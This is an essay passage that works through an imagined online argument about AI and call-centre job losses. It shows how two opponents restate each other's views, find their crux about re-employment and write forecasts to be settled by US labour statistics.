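Imagine that Dan, who organises call-centre workers, posts that AI is a scam for sacking people and will wipe out half of all office jobs by Christmas. Priya, whose company sells customer-service software, answers that people like him would have banned the spreadsheet. Dan calls her a parasite. He adds that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now" (described in Görgen, 2026, *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*). Priya says that economists are always wrong. The statement shows that its signers are worried, but at four sentences it is too short to explain why.

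A moderator asks Priya and Dan to restate each other's views. Priya says that Dan expects employers to cut staff whether or not the software does the job well, and expects those people to end up out of work or on lower pay while shareholders keep the savings. Dan accepts this and drops the words "by Christmas" from his claim. He says that Priya expects software to take the dull calls and the workers to move to better jobs, as workers did after earlier waves of automation. She accepts that, but adds that she has never claimed nobody would lose out.

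Both now make arguments that are common on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Koçak and colleagues found 17 speakers who said that automating routine tasks moves people up to better work. Their opponents mostly reply that the gains will go to a few, or that the old pattern will not repeat because AI automates thinking itself.

Priya and Dan agree that call centres will lose some jobs and that a customer stuck with a bad chatbot is worse off. They disagree about a levy that Dan wants on companies that replace staff with software, to pay for retraining. Dan would want the levy for ten thousand people as much as for a million, so agreeing on the number of jobs lost wouldn't settle the argument. Their disagreement depends on whether office workers who lose their jobs find new ones about as easily as other people do. Priya says she would support the levy if they don't, and Dan would settle for ordinary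 unemployment benefits if they do.

They write down two forecasts, both to be settled by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics:

| Forecast | Dan | Priya |
|---|---|---|
| The bureau's household survey will show at least 15% fewer customer service representatives on average in 2028 than in 2025 | 75% | 35% |
| In the bureau's January 2028 survey of people who lost long-held jobs, the gap in re-employment between those from sales and office jobs and everyone else will be at least five points wider than in January 2024 | 65% | 20% |

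The job count measures how large the losses are, and the re-employment gap tests the crux. They compare office workers with everyone else because a recession would make it harder for both groups to find work, and Dan could otherwise win by luck. If the gap widens that much, Dan's Brier score on it will be about 0.12 and Priya's 0.64. If it doesn't, his will be 0.42 and hers 0.04. The survey covers fairly few people who lost office jobs, so a five-point change could be chance, and they agree to look at the 2030 survey as well. A reporter they both trust keeps the record.

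Neither forecast can settle what society owes someone who loses a job so that everyone else can have cheaper service. Even if nine in ten people who lost their jobs found work quickly, Dan might still want the levy to help the tenth. The same disagreement over values divided Altman and Dalio, and Priya and Dan can at least now see that they are having it.

### When not to debate

Some people argue without trying to find anything out. It is risky to infer this from their job or friends, but their conduct can show it. They may repeat a figure after admitting it is wrong, change the claim each time somebody answers it, or reject every restatement of their position, even one in their own words. There is little point in looking for a crux with such a person, but a false claim that is spreading still needs an answer for its readers' sake. A written correction can provide one without giving the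 person a platform.

People are entitled to make some choices without winning an argument first. A patient can refuse to have software listen to her consultation, even if her doctor argues better. If a company wants a town's water for a data centre, its engineers should answer questions about wells and hot summers as fully as they can, because the residents need accurate figures. The residents may then vote against the project because they like the valley as it is, without having to convince the engineers.
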